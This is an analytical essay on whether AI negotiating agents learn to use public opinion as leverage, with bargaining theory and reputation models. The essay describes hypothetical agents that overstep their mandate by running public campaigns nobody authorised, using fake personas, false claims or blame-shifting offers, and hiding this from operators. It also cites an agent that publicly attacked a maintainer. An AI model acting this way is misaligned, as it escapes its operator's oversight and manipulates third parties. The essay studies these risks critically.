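# AI bargaining agents and public opinion: whether they learn to influence third parties for leverage

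## What it would mean for a bargaining agent to use public opinion

A bargaining agent is an AI system that negotiates, buys or sells for a person or organisation, and can take actions such as sending messages. Its operator is whoever deploys it and sets its goal, and its counterpart is the party it bargains with, human or AI. Most of the ways an agent can get better terms involve only the counterpart, such as making offers, arguing or waiting. But people outside the talks can also affect the terms, because their anger or support can change what a side loses if the talks fail. Unions, governments and companies have long tried to influence such people. It is less clear whether AI agents come to do the same when nobody has suggested it.

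Private insurers and hospitals in the United States routinely use this tactic when they negotiate the prices that insurers pay for their members' care. When a contract lapses, the hospital falls "out of network", and members usually have to pay more to use it or go elsewhere. Brown University School of Public Health's *Healthcare’s high-stakes game of brinkmanship threatens patient care* (2026) describes a study of 14,918 hospital–insurer relationships between August 2021 and July 2025. Jason Buxbaum and his team searched news reports, public notices and press releases, and found 1,249 cases (about 8%) in which one side publicly threatened to end the contract. The hospital left the network in only 28% of those cases.

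Now suppose a hospital has an AI agent negotiate its next contract renewal with an insurer. The current contract runs out on 31 December, and the operator tells the agent to get the highest rates it can. The agent exchanges messages with the insurer's negotiator. The hospital also uses the agent for routine announcements, so it can post on the hospital's public accounts and write to patients. Nobody has told it to post anything about the talks, but in November, when they are stuck, it posts that the insurer is about to cut families off from their doctors. Patients ring the insurer to complain, a few employers start looking at other plans, and the insurer's next offer is higher.

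### What public anger is worth

Suppose a contract is worth 100 units of money to the hospital and the insurer together. The two sides bargain over how to split this surplus, S. Each side has a disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if they reach no deal. The hospital's, d1, comes from other patients and from the insurer's members who keep coming at out-of-network prices. The insurer's, d2, comes from members who keep paying premiums even though the hospital has left the network.

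The standard prediction for the split comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. Among them: no other deal would be better for both sides, two sides in identical positions get the same, and striking out options that nobody would have picked changes nothing. He proved that only one outcome qualifies, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement, (x1 − d1)(x2 − d2), where x1 and x2 are what the hospital and the insurer end up with. If payoffs are simply money, x1 and x2 add up to S, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. So both sides gain the same amount over their disagreement payoffs, and the hospital gets

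x1 = (S + d1 − d2) / 2

With S = 100 and d1 = d2 = 20, a deal adds 60 over no deal. The two sides split that equally, so each ends up with 50. After the post goes out, public anger lowers the insurer's disagreement payoff to 0. A deal now adds 80, each side takes 40 of it, and the hospital ends up with 60 and the insurer with 40. The care and its cost haven't changed, but the hospital gains 10 because the insurer would now do worse without a deal. This is an example of leverage, which is any change in payoffs or beliefs that makes the counterpart accept worse terms.

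Nash's first paper does not cover public campaigns, because it assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases in which threats play a role. In that version, each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and those choices set d1 and d2 before the two sides agree on a split.

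The tactic is also limited because only the gap between d1 and d2 affects the split. A campaign that lowers both sides' disagreement payoffs by 20 leaves the split at 50 each, and something like that could easily happen. *Local patients grapple with possibly of losing HaysMed as in-network provider* (Janney, 2026) reports reactions in western Kansas, where Hays Medical Center had announced that it would end its contract with Blue Cross Blue Shield unless it got higher rates. Several patients said they would keep the insurer and leave the hospital. One said her diabetic husband could not switch insurance companies. Patients like these lower the hospital's disagreement payoff.

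The anger also has to depend on there being no deal. If members are so disgusted that they leave the insurer even after a deal, the insurer loses 20 either way. S then falls to 80 and d2 falls by 20, so the hospital's share is (80 + 20 − 0)/2, which is again 50, and the hospital gains nothing from the harm to the insurer. An agent that bargained well would look for anger that a settlement would end.

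"No deal" can mean a continuing dispute or a permanent exit. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) separates what a party gets while the dispute continues (its inside option) from what it gets if someone walks away for good (its outside option). A worse outside option often makes no difference. In Muthoo's example, a corrupt policeman catches a thief with a stolen million dollars. The policeman gets nothing by reporting the thief, so his threat to do so is not credible, and they split the money evenly however harsh the penalty would have been. Similarly, if the hospital would rather take 50 than leave, it gains nothing from making a permanent exit worse for the insurer. It does gain from losses that the insurer suffers during the dispute, or would suffer if the talks collapsed by accident.

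The figure of 60 therefore holds only for some kinds of loss. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two sides that take turns making offers, under pressure from either impatience or a risk of breakdown. As that pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches the Nash split, provided the disagreement point is chosen to fit the situation.

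In hospital disputes, a good part of the loss seems to come early. Contracts often renew on 1 January, and Levin-Scherz (2026) observes in *Why Hospital-Payer Fights Are About to Get Worse* that hospitals have more leverage around open enrollment, when people choose next year's plan. A member who switches in November costs the insurer money before any contract has lapsed. Lapses can also be short. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, reported on one between UNC's hospitals and the insurer Cigna that ended in a new deal after twelve days.

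Prager and Tilipman (2025), in *Regulating Out-of-Network Hospital Payments*, estimated how much disagreement payoffs affect real prices by fitting a bargaining model to data from New Hampshire, where insurers without a contract paid hospitals about 55% more than the in-network price. In their simulations, halving those out-of-network payments lowered the negotiated in-network prices by 14 to 29%, depending on the insurer. That is a large effect, but the model assumes Nash's split, so the simulations estimate the size of the effect if the theory is right and don't test the theory itself. Regulation also changes a disagreement payoff directly, whereas a post has to change people's minds first.

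### Judges, counterparts and outsiders

An agent might influence many people who are not an audience in the relevant sense. Some are judges, whose choice is itself the payoff, such as a voter in a campaign or a customer in a shop. If the hospital's agent writes an advertisement and a patient books a knee operation, the patient is a judge. The insurer's negotiator is the counterpart, and persuading her to accept a higher rate is ordinary bargaining.

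A third-party audience consists of people outside the negotiation whose opinion can change what either side gains or loses. The patient who reads the November post has no say over the rate. Her complaint matters because it harms the insurer, and the hospital gains only if the insurer gives way. Outsiders can include a side's own supporters, who may punish it for backing down from a public demand. Political scientists call that penalty an audience cost. The same patient can be a judge of the advertisement and an outsider to the contract, so her role depends on how she affects the agent's payoff.

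In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to influence other AI agents in five settings. In one, an agent sought a compliance reviewer's approval for a proposal that broke data-protection policy. In another, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. In all five, the aim was to change the target's own behaviour. No setting required an agent to influence an outsider so that someone else would concede, which takes at least one more step of reasoning about other parties.

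Their definitions carry over well, however. Persuasion changes behaviour through information, arguments or framing that the target takes into its own reasoning, deception through false beliefs, and coercion by threatening or imposing costs. A message to a third-party audience has two targets and can be classified differently for each. A post that angers patients can coerce the insurer whether it is true or false, but it persuades the patients if it is true and deceives them if it is false.

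### Three claims that need separate evidence

"AI agents use public opinion for leverage" combines three claims: that an agent can change public opinion, that it would gain from doing so, and that it starts doing so unprompted. Any of these can be true without the others. An agent may write very persuasive appeals but gain no leverage from them because every member's employer picks the insurer and nobody can leave. It may be able to gain from a post but never make one. It may also start posting unprompted but do it badly, changing nobody's mind and gaining nothing, which would still be worth knowing.

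The agent can gain leverage by changing what the other side believes about public opinion, without changing opinion itself. Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences, but real negotiators do not. If a few hundred invented complaints convince the insurer that its members are furious, the insurer may raise its offer even though the members are calm.

Researchers have begun to distinguish a model's ability to manipulate people from its inclination to do so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India, measures efficacy (whether manipulation changes what participants believe and do) separately from propensity (how far the model behaves manipulatively). Neither measure covers whether the influence would help the agent in a negotiation. That depends on what the counterpart would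 lose, which an experimenter has to build into the setting.

Most evidence on agents' ability to influence others comes from agents that were told to do so. In the three settings where Smith and colleagues had one agent seek approval from another, an instruction to deceive raised the approval rate by about 31 percentage points, an instruction to persuade by 19 and an instruction to coerce by 6. Some of this increase came from persistence, since the instructed agents could continue after a refusal and the comparison agents could not. Smith and colleagues criticise earlier persuasion studies because models that persuade when told to show that they follow instructions, not that they strategise independently. The same limit applies to their own main results, which they designed to measure capability.

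An agent discovers a tactic unprompted when it arrives at one that its instructions neither named nor asked for. Testing for this requires runs in which the agent has a goal, a way to reach outsiders and no advice about methods. Such runs can be hard to arrange. In the meeting-time negotiation, for example, even the comparison agents were told to bargain fairly.

### Where the behaviour could come from

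If the hospital's agent does post, there are four plausible origins, and they call for different remedies. They also leave different traces.

- Reward during training. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If episodes with a public post ended in better contracts, the model would post more. To check, one would train two copies of a model, one in a world where outsiders' opinions affect the deal and one where they do not. Posting should rise over training in the first copy only. It might then persist for a while in new situations where it no longer pays.
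- Planning within the task. The agent works out from the facts in front of it that the insurer fears losing members, and posts for that reason. This is instrumental influence: influencing people because it helps to reach another goal, and only while it does. Here the test needs no retraining. Tell the agent that enrollment has closed and members cannot leave, and the posts should stop at once.
- Imitation of human texts. Hospitals and insurers publish a great many statements blaming each other, and models learn from text of this kind. An imitating agent would post when the situation looks like a familiar hospital dispute, even if posting gains nothing. It would do so much less in an invented trade with the same payoffs and no tradition of press releases.
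- An operator's instruction. Someone wrote "put public pressure on them" in the prompt, or left last year's media plan among the agent's files. Remove the sentence or the file and run the case again.

These origins can combine. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model sometimes tries, and the first tries probably come from imitation. Instruction is also hard to define, since telling an agent with a posting tool to win by any means at least hints that it should use the tool. A fair test would give the agent many tools, most of them irrelevant to the deal. Single incidents seldom show which origin was responsible, because nobody can replay them with one fact changed. One example is the agent that published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of the matplotlib software library after he rejected its code.

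### What would be wrong with it

Going public with a dispute is often acceptable. Patients in Hays had good reason to want to know, before they chose a plan, that their hospital might leave the network. The hospital would have treated them worse by keeping the dispute quiet until January. Among humans, the tactic isn't a sign of desperation or bad character either. Buxbaum's team found it more often among hospitals with positive margins and high prices, especially where both sides had substantial but not overwhelming market power.

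Public pressure can harm third parties even when every word is true. Patients bear weeks of uncertainty, and Buxbaum speaks of "profound alarm". The Nash formula leaves out these harms because it includes only the two bargainers' payoffs. An agent whose only goal is a better rate has no reason to consider them either, unless someone gives it one.

An agent's appeal to the public can be more troubling than a press release in four ways. The agent may conceal who is speaking, for example by posting as a worried mother, so that readers cannot discount the message as a bargaining move. It may also say false things, such as that the insurer has already decided to drop the hospital. Both tactics are old. A newer one is to write a different letter to each of forty thousand patients, naming their doctor and next appointment, where a press office would put out one statement for everyone. Because these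 letters cost almost nothing to write, campaigns that were never worth the staff time become worth running.

The last is the lack of a mandate. The hospital asked its agent to negotiate, and running a public campaign is a separate decision with separate risks. Patients may blame the hospital, and it may have to negotiate with the same insurer again in three years. A board could reasonably decide to take those risks, but here the board never got to decide, and a better contract does not change that. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individual users, makes the general point that reaching a deal does not prove the agent represented its user faithfully. An operator who checks only the final rate would see 60 instead of the expected 50, and might well be pleased without knowing about the campaign.

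## Theory: public commitments, audience costs and blame

In the hospital example, the agent's post raises the rate by making the insurer's position worse. Much of the theory of public bargaining is about a stranger tactic, in which a negotiator uses the public to make its own position worse.

### Gaining strength by giving up freedom

The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in the 1950s. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that it came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a well-known book on game theory. He then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

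Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) starts from the fact that both sides usually prefer a whole range of deals to no deal. If the hospital and the insurer have 100 to share and each gets 20 without a deal, both gain from any deal that gives the hospital between 20 and 80. Each side would take less than it is asking for, and the other side knows it, so neither has much reason to believe a "final" offer. Nash's conditions pick out one deal in the range, but Schelling saw nothing in the logic of the situation that would force real negotiators to settle on it. He concluded that tactics decide the outcome, and that a side can win by making further concessions impossible or very damaging for itself, as long as the other side can see that it has done so. The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

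His main illustration is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer just says he won't go higher, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with somebody else that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

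The seller can try to undo the bet by offering the person who holds it a small sum to release the buyer, since that person gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling notes that bets with many people would be harder to undo, because bringing them all into the talks would cost too much. This helps explain why publics are useful for making commitments. A public promise is like a bet with thousands of people, and the counterpart can't pay them all to release the negotiator from it.

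His most realistic example is of union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the firm could pay $2, and perhaps even that negotiators who fail to get close to it are incompetent. Management then has to bargain with officials who would lose control of the union, or their own positions, if they accepted much less. Governments do something similar before international talks when they make statements "calculated to arouse a public opinion that permits no concessions to be made".

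Schelling noted that a public commitment works only if the public can see both the opening demand and the final outcome, since otherwise nobody can tell that the negotiator retreated. The counterpart can also help a negotiator escape a promise, for example by replacing part of a wage rise with benefits that have no clear wage equivalent. An insurer facing a hospital's public demand for a 9% rise might offer 5% plus quality bonuses and let the hospital announce that it got what it wanted. Because the hospital has this way out, its commitment is weaker from the start.

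### Why a threat becomes credible when retreat has a price

Schelling argued mostly in words and examples. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, included the public in a formal model of a crisis between two states. At each moment, each leader chooses to escalate, back down or attack. If one backs down, the other state gets the disputed prize and the leader who backed down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. If one attacks, both states get the payoffs of a war. Each leader knows their own state's cost of war but is unsure of the other's.

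Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, solves a simple version without that uncertainty, in which the two states differ only in how fast their audience costs grow. Suppose that each state would lose 12 in a war, and that the audience cost grows by 3 a week in state A and by 2 a week in state B. After four weeks, A's leader would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, and from then on would never back down. B's leader would lose only 8 by backing down at that point, so B would give in. But B would lose nothing by giving in on the first day, so it does that instead. State A gets the prize without a war, and neither leader incurs an audience cost.

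Uncertainty makes crises last longer, but it also allows a threat to be informative. Suppose war would cost state A either 4 or 12, and state B does not know which. On the first day, backing down costs nothing, so A prefers it to war in either case. Two weeks later, backing down costs 6. If war would cost 4, A's leader now prefers to fight. If war would cost 12, the leader still prefers to retreat, and has lost 6 by bluffing. Bluffers therefore have a reason to drop out early, so B can infer that a state still escalating after two weeks is more likely to be willing to fight, which B could not infer from threats that A could withdraw at no cost.

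Fearon found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Observable differences in military strength have no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because leaders already considered them when deciding whether to enter it. He expected democracies to benefit most, but thought that leaders of both democracies and non-democracies "would want to be able to generate significant audience costs".

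In a later paper, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. A leader who ties their hands is penalised only if they back down, while one who sinks costs spends resources up front whatever happens, for example by mobilising troops. A hospital ties its hands when it publicly promises its nurses that it will refuse any rate below a certain level. It sinks costs when it pays now for a call centre to help patients change insurer.

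A stronger audience may not always help. In Özyurt's version of the game, each side thinks the other may be a leader who never backs down. Audience costs that grow faster can then be a disadvantage, particularly when the prize is small compared with the cost of war, although a cost that is higher by a fixed amount from the beginning still helps. He offers this disadvantage as one explanation for why historical studies find that leaders use the tactic only occasionally. *Going Private*, a study of American presidents in international crises, gives another explanation, which is that leaders cannot fully predict how an audience will react, so engaging it can leave them less credible than before.

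It is also unclear why a sensible public would punish retreat, since people don't think worse of a poker player who folds after a failed bluff. Fearon's informal answer was that citizens who could write a "wage contract" for their leader would include this penalty because it makes the leader a stronger bargainer. *The accountability of politicians in international crises* (Ashworth and Ramsay, 2022) tested that answer in a model where a citizen sets in advance how likely a leader is to keep office after staying out of a crisis, settling one, or fighting a war.

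The best contract for the citizen always treats a leader who starts a crisis and then settles worse than one who never started it. Otherwise, leaders with weak prospects in a war would start crises in the hope of a generous offer. But Fearon's model requires the public to treat a leader who settles worse than one who fights. This is best for citizens only when war would be very damaging. When war would do little damage, they do better to reward a leader for backing down, because leaders tend to be too willing to fight. So a public that cares only about results will sometimes refuse to impose the audience cost its negotiator would like.

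### A public demand in numbers

In Fearon's model, states win or lose the whole prize, whereas a hospital and an insurer divide one. Leventoǧlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, studied negotiators who announce a demand to their own public before the talks and incur a penalty if they settle for less. A simplified case shows how much a negotiator can gain from such a commitment.

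Suppose the hospital publicly demands D, and its public makes it pay k for every unit by which the deal falls short. If it accepts a share x below D, it keeps x minus a penalty of k(D − x). It will accept only if that is at least its disagreement payoff d:

x − k(D − x) ≥ d

Rearranging gives the smallest share that the hospital will take:

x ≥ (d + kD) / (1 + k)

With d = 20, D = 90 and k = 1, the hospital's minimum is (20 + 90)/2 = 55, up from 20 before the announcement. The hospital would now reject the old split of 50, because it would be 40 short of its demand and keep only 10 after the penalty, compared with 20 if it walked away. The insurer still prefers any deal that leaves it more than 20, so it will go up to 80 for the hospital's share. The two sides are now bargaining over the range from 55 to 80.

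A bigger demand can leave the hospital worse off. With a demand of 90, Nash's solution picks the middle of the range, which is 67.5. The hospital is 22.5 short of its demand and keeps only 45 after the penalty, less than the 50 it would have received with no public demand. If it had demanded 60, its minimum would have been 40, and Nash's solution would have picked 60, the middle of the range from 40 to 80. The hospital would have met its demand and incurred no penalty. An AI agent that an operator scores on the contract rate alone would prefer the demand of 90, because it produces a higher rate and the score does not count the hospital's penalty.

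All of this assumes that walking away carries no audience cost. The right-hand side of the inequality is d with no penalty subtracted, so the public punishes a weak deal but not a failure to reach one. Suppose instead that the public treats both as falling short. A hospital left with 20 is 70 below its demand and incurs a penalty of 70, so its payoff from no deal is −50. The condition becomes x − (90 − x) ≥ −50, and the minimum the hospital will accept falls back to 20, the same as without the announcement.

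Which version applies depends on the audience. Union members who voted for a strike may well admire officials who walk out. Patients mostly want to keep their doctors and have little interest in the rate, so they would probably punish a hospital more for a lapsed contract than for a poor one. If a hospital wants to bind itself to a position, its agent should therefore make the promise to nurses and doctors whose pay depends on the contract, not to patients.

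Both sides can also use the tactic. If the insurer announces a demand of 90 to its own customers and faces the same penalty, it needs at least 55 too. The two minimums add up to 110, but there are only 100 to share, so no deal is possible. This can happen without either side being reckless, as in Schelling's example of two parties who bargain by letter, each of whom may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives.

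More modest demands can also hurt both sides. If each demands 60, each needs at least 40, so a deal is possible. They split the money equally at 50, but each falls 10 short of its demand and ends up with 40 after the penalty. If neither had made a public demand, each would have received 50. Leventoǧlu and Tarar found a similar trap in their model. When the two negotiators face similar penalties, each gains by making a high public demand whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither could. Leventoǧlu and Tarar saw this as a reason to negotiate in secret, and Schelling had also suggested that two sides who fear a stalemate might agree to keep the public out.

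*Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoǧlu, 2009) applied the argument to war. In their model, public commitments give leverage even if each side already knows everything about the other, so they can work purely as coercion. When both sides use them, war becomes possible.

Complete breakdown may be too strong a prediction for contract talks, since negotiators can usually back down if they accept the penalty for doing so. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) builds on Schelling's essay with a model that allows for this. The two sides either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands, wait, and then concede at a penalty. A hospital contract that lapses for two weeks and then resumes would fit the second pattern.

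### Sides that disagree among themselves

So far each negotiator has faced a single public with a single view. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) described international negotiations as two-level games, in which each government bargains with other governments and, at the same time, with groups at home whose support it needs. That support can be informal, so the model applies to more than treaties that a parliament must ratify. A hospital negotiator may need the board to sign a deal and, in practice, also need senior doctors not to revolt against it.

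Putnam called the set of deals that a side's own people would approve its win-set. An agreement is possible only where the two win-sets overlap. A small win-set can be an advantage, because a negotiator whose board will reject anything under 55 can truthfully say so, and the insurer then has to offer at least 55 to get a deal. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture. But if the win-sets are too small, they won't overlap. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, which failed because of domestic politics.

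A constraint at home does not always produce good terms, either. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models voters who choose between candidates based on what they expect each one to do next. In this model, the supposed advantage of hawkish leaders can lead them to reject deals that would have helped both countries, and in extreme cases to accept worse terms than a dove would get.

Outside pressure can also help officials overcome opposition within their own government, a use that has little to do with commitment. In Putnam's main example, the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1% of national income, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government had already wanted the policy but could not get it past colleagues, though each country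 appeared to have given way to the others. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the German measures and "let himself be pushed". American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports.

An insurer is probably divided in the same way. Its finance department wants low rates, while the people who sell plans to employers want the hospital in the network and would pay more to keep it there. A few hundred complaints from patients give the sales staff an argument to use in internal meetings. The insurer could then raise its offer even if hardly any members would have left, because the complaints helped the sales staff prevail. An agent (or a researcher) that modelled the insurer as a single calculating party would miss this. Putnam thought that foreign pressure would have failed at Bonn without support inside each country, which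 suggests that complaints can't work in this way if nobody at the insurer already wants to pay more.

### Offers made to be refused

In the models above, the public punishes a negotiator for conceding. The public can also form a view about why talks failed. Groseclose and McCarty (2000), in *The Politics of Blame*, study two negotiators who send signals to a third party through the offers they make and reject. In their example, the United States Congress writes a bill that the president can only sign or veto.

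Congress and the president know each other's preferences. Voters do not know the president's preferences, so they infer them from the bill and whether he signs or vetoes it. The president wants to look moderate, and Congress wants him to look extreme. Congress could write a bill that both prefer to the current law, and he would sign it. It can instead write a bill that it knows he will veto and that voters will think only an extremist could veto. Congress then gives up a law it prefers to the current one in order to damage his standing with voters.

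The two sides can therefore fail to reach a deal that would have improved policy for both, even though neither is uncertain about the other. In this case the audience misjudges, whereas the usual explanation for failed bargaining is that each side misjudges what the other will accept. The published version, *The politics of blame* (2001), derives the testable prediction that a president's approval should drop after a veto.

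The hospital could do this too. It might announce that it will accept a rise of only 4% if the insurer stops reviewing expensive treatments before paying for them, knowing that the insurer will refuse because of that condition. Patients then read that the insurer has turned down 4%. The announcement is true, but it leaves them with a false idea of why the talks are stuck.

The trick depends on the audience not noticing it. In a later survey experiment, reported in *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide?*, people who learned that Congress had provoked a veto were more likely to blame Congress.

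Congress can gain from talks that fail, because voters choose who holds office and so are judges in the sense used earlier. The hospital, however, wants a contract, so blame helps it mainly before a lapse, if the insurer expects to be blamed for one and pays more to avoid it.

### What carries over to an AI agent

Public opinion can change a bargain by making it harder for one side to back down, by making it harder for the other side to refuse, or by shifting the blame if talks fail. An AI agent has no voters and no office to lose, but its operator has a public, so the question in each case is whether the agent can make use of that public.

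Of the three mechanisms, making refusal more damaging to the insurer carries over most easily to AI agents. The November post worked this way. The agent needs a way to reach people who can hurt the insurer, but it doesn't need anyone to trust it or hold it to a commitment. This mechanism is probably also the easiest for an agent to find, because it takes few steps of reasoning.

It is harder for an agent to make backing down worse for its own operator. Suppose the agent posts on the hospital's account that the hospital will never accept less than 90. This strengthens the hospital's position only if its public would punish it for breaking the promise, and the hospital can offer the unusually good excuse that its software made the promise without permission. If most people accept that excuse, k might be 0.1 instead of 1, and the hospital's minimum rises from 20 to only about 26. The insurer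 can work this out too. If people reject the excuse, the hospital is bound by a promise nobody there chose to make, and is punished when it settles for less.

An operator can try to commit itself through the agent without involving the public. Schelling pointed out that a human bargaining agent can hold a firm position if its instructions are hard to change and the other side can see them. An operator could tell an AI agent to refuse anything below 60, or could implement Fearon's "wage contract" literally by training the agent with a penalty for settling below a target. The agent would then bargain as if it faced an audience cost. But the insurer has to know about the instruction and believe it will last, and someone at the hospital can quickly rewrite a prompt or call the insurer and close the deal themselves. A public promise would make the instruction visible and harder to drop, which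 gives a capable agent a reason to seek one.

Shifting blame depends on both the operator's public and the insurer's, which in this example are largely the same patients. Suppose that patients' anger over a lapse would cause 20 units of harm, and that they would blame both sides equally. Each side's disagreement payoff falls from 20 to 10, and the split stays at 50. If the agent gets patients to put all the blame on the insurer, the disagreement payoffs become 20 for the hospital and 0 for the insurer, and the hospital gets 60. It gains as much as it did from the November post, with no increase in total anger. The agent may not have to post anything. If it expects the offers to become public later, it can write them to look reasonable to patients, and a record of its public messages would show nothing unusual.

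The hospital's ability to disown its agent matters much more for promises about the hospital's own conduct than for pressure on the insurer. A hospital can withdraw a promise by saying it never authorised the promise, but withdrawing the November post would not bring back the members who had already left the insurer.

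## Theory: reputation and who can hold one

A hospital that cannot bind itself to a demand may still do well if the insurer suspects it will never give in. A party's reputation is what others believe about its type, such as how likely it is to hold out forever. *Gambling over Public Opinion* (Basak and Deb, 2020) models bargaining in which public opinion gives leverage by lowering the payoff from compromise. Reputation, by contrast, can give leverage without changing any payoff, because only the counterpart's beliefs have to change.

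### A small doubt about toughness

The economist Reinhard Selten posed a puzzle about a chain store that faces a possible rival in each of its towns, one town after another. The chain loses money if it fights a rival with price cuts, but not if it shares the town. In the last town there is nobody left to scare off, so the chain will share it, and the rival enters. The rival in the second-last town can see that a fight there would change nothing later, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights. This is a puzzle because common sense suggests that the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

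Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small chance that the chain benefits from fighting. A chain that doesn't benefit now has a reason to fight anyway, since giving way once would reveal its type to every later rival. In their example, rivals initially think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the chain benefits from fighting. Each rival would gain 0.5 by entering if the chain gave way and lose 0.5 if it fought. Nobody enters until the last three towns, whether there are ten towns or a hundred.

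In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar result with rivals who suspect that the chain follows a fixed rule. They also found that a reputation is worth more the more often its holder can use it. An insurer that negotiates with hundreds of hospitals therefore has more reason to endure a damaging dispute with one of them than that hospital does.

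In these models, only the chain has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also studied a version in which a single rival has one too. That version, which looks more like a contract dispute, is a game of chicken in which each side keeps fighting, hoping the other will stop first.

### Two sides that may never give in

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) sets out the standard model of such a dispute. Suppose the hospital and the insurer each demand 0.6 of the value a deal adds over no deal. The demands total 1.2, so one side has to concede. The side that concedes gets 0.4, and the other gets 0.6.

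Each side assigns probability z to the other being a stubborn type that never takes less than its demand. An ordinary side would concede at once if it were sure the other was stubborn, but it can also pretend to be stubborn. Abreu and Gul proved that when both sides can make offers frequently, the first to soften its demand reveals that it is ordinary and does about as badly as if it had conceded. So an ordinary side effectively chooses only when to concede.

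Let each side have a discount rate of 0.1 a week, which measures how fast a deal loses value with delay. By waiting, the hospital loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a week on the share it could have now. If the insurer concedes, the hospital gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.2. Waiting is exactly worth its cost if the insurer concedes at a rate of 0.2 a week, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. At a faster rate the hospital would never concede, and at a slower one it would concede immediately. With demands a1 and a2 and discount rates r1 and r2, side i's concession rate is

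λi = rj(1 − ai) / (a1 + a2 − 1)

where j is the other side. A rate of 0.2 a week means about an 18% chance of conceding in any given week.

Only ordinary types concede, so each week a side holds out, it looks more likely to be stubborn. At this rate, a 1% belief that a side is stubborn grows to certainty in about 23 weeks. Both sides must become certain about each other at the same moment. If the hospital became certain first that the insurer was stubborn, an ordinary hospital would concede at that point. An ordinary insurer would expect this and stop conceding just beforehand, so its rate of concession could not have been constant.

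When both sides start with a 1% chance of being stubborn, neither concedes at the outset. An ordinary side is indifferent between waiting and conceding, so it expects only the 0.40 it would get by conceding at once. The two sides' expectations add up to 0.80, and delay destroys the other 0.20. Levin (2006) points out in *Bargaining and Reputation* that permanent deadlock is rare because it requires both sides to be stubborn. Here the chance of that is 1 in 10,000.

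Now suppose the insurer comes to believe that the hospital is stubborn with probability 10%. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, describe the dispute as a race to certainty, and the hospital would now win it in 11.5 weeks against the insurer's 23. For the two to finish together, the insurer must concede at the very start with probability

1 − z2 × z1^(−λ2/λ1) = 1 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.9

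where z1 is the belief about the hospital and z2 the belief about the insurer. An insurer that still holds out after that looks stubborn with probability 10%, and the race is level again. The hospital expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

An ordinary insurer still expects 0.40, so the hospital's extra 0.18 comes entirely from avoiding delay. In the earlier contract, where a deal added 60 units, this is worth about 11 units. The November post gained the hospital 10 units by making the insurer worse off.

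Here both sides concede at the same rate, so the formula reduces to 1 − z2/z1, and only the ratio of the two beliefs matters. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) starts from this formula. If both sides begin with a 1% reputation for stubbornness, raising the hospital's to 2% makes the insurer concede at once half the time. Talk that lowers the insurer's reputation to 0.1% works as well as talk that raises the hospital's to 10%.

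A greedier demand weakens the side that makes it. If the hospital insists on 0.7 and both beliefs are 1%, the hospital's concession rate falls to 0.1 and the insurer's to 0.13, so the hospital loses the race and must concede immediately with probability 0.68. The hospital's expected payoff stays at 0.40, while the insurer's rises from 0.40 to about 0.51.

Looking stubborn can also be pointless. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a result by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel for cases where each side would rather leave than accept the other's demand. If the insurer can get 0.45 by signing with a different hospital, it will leave once it believes this hospital will never take less than 0.6. When both sides have such an alternative, neither tries to look stubborn and they settle at once.

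People seem to understand the basic idea. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in a laboratory experiment, and participants copied the demands of stubborn types. Fanning and Wolitzky note that many participants still asked for an equal split and that disputes lasted longer than the theory predicts. It seems safer to rely on the model for the direction of an effect than for a figure like 0.9.

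### What outsiders' talk is worth

If the hospital held out to look stubborn, its reputation would take 11.5 weeks to rise from 1% to 10%, and by then a deal would be worth less than a third of what it is worth today. The hospital wouldn't gain an advantage either, because the insurer's reputation would grow just as fast. A newspaper story that the hospital's board has sworn never to accept less could raise the hospital's reputation as much in a day without raising the insurer's, and an agent with access to email could brief the reporter.

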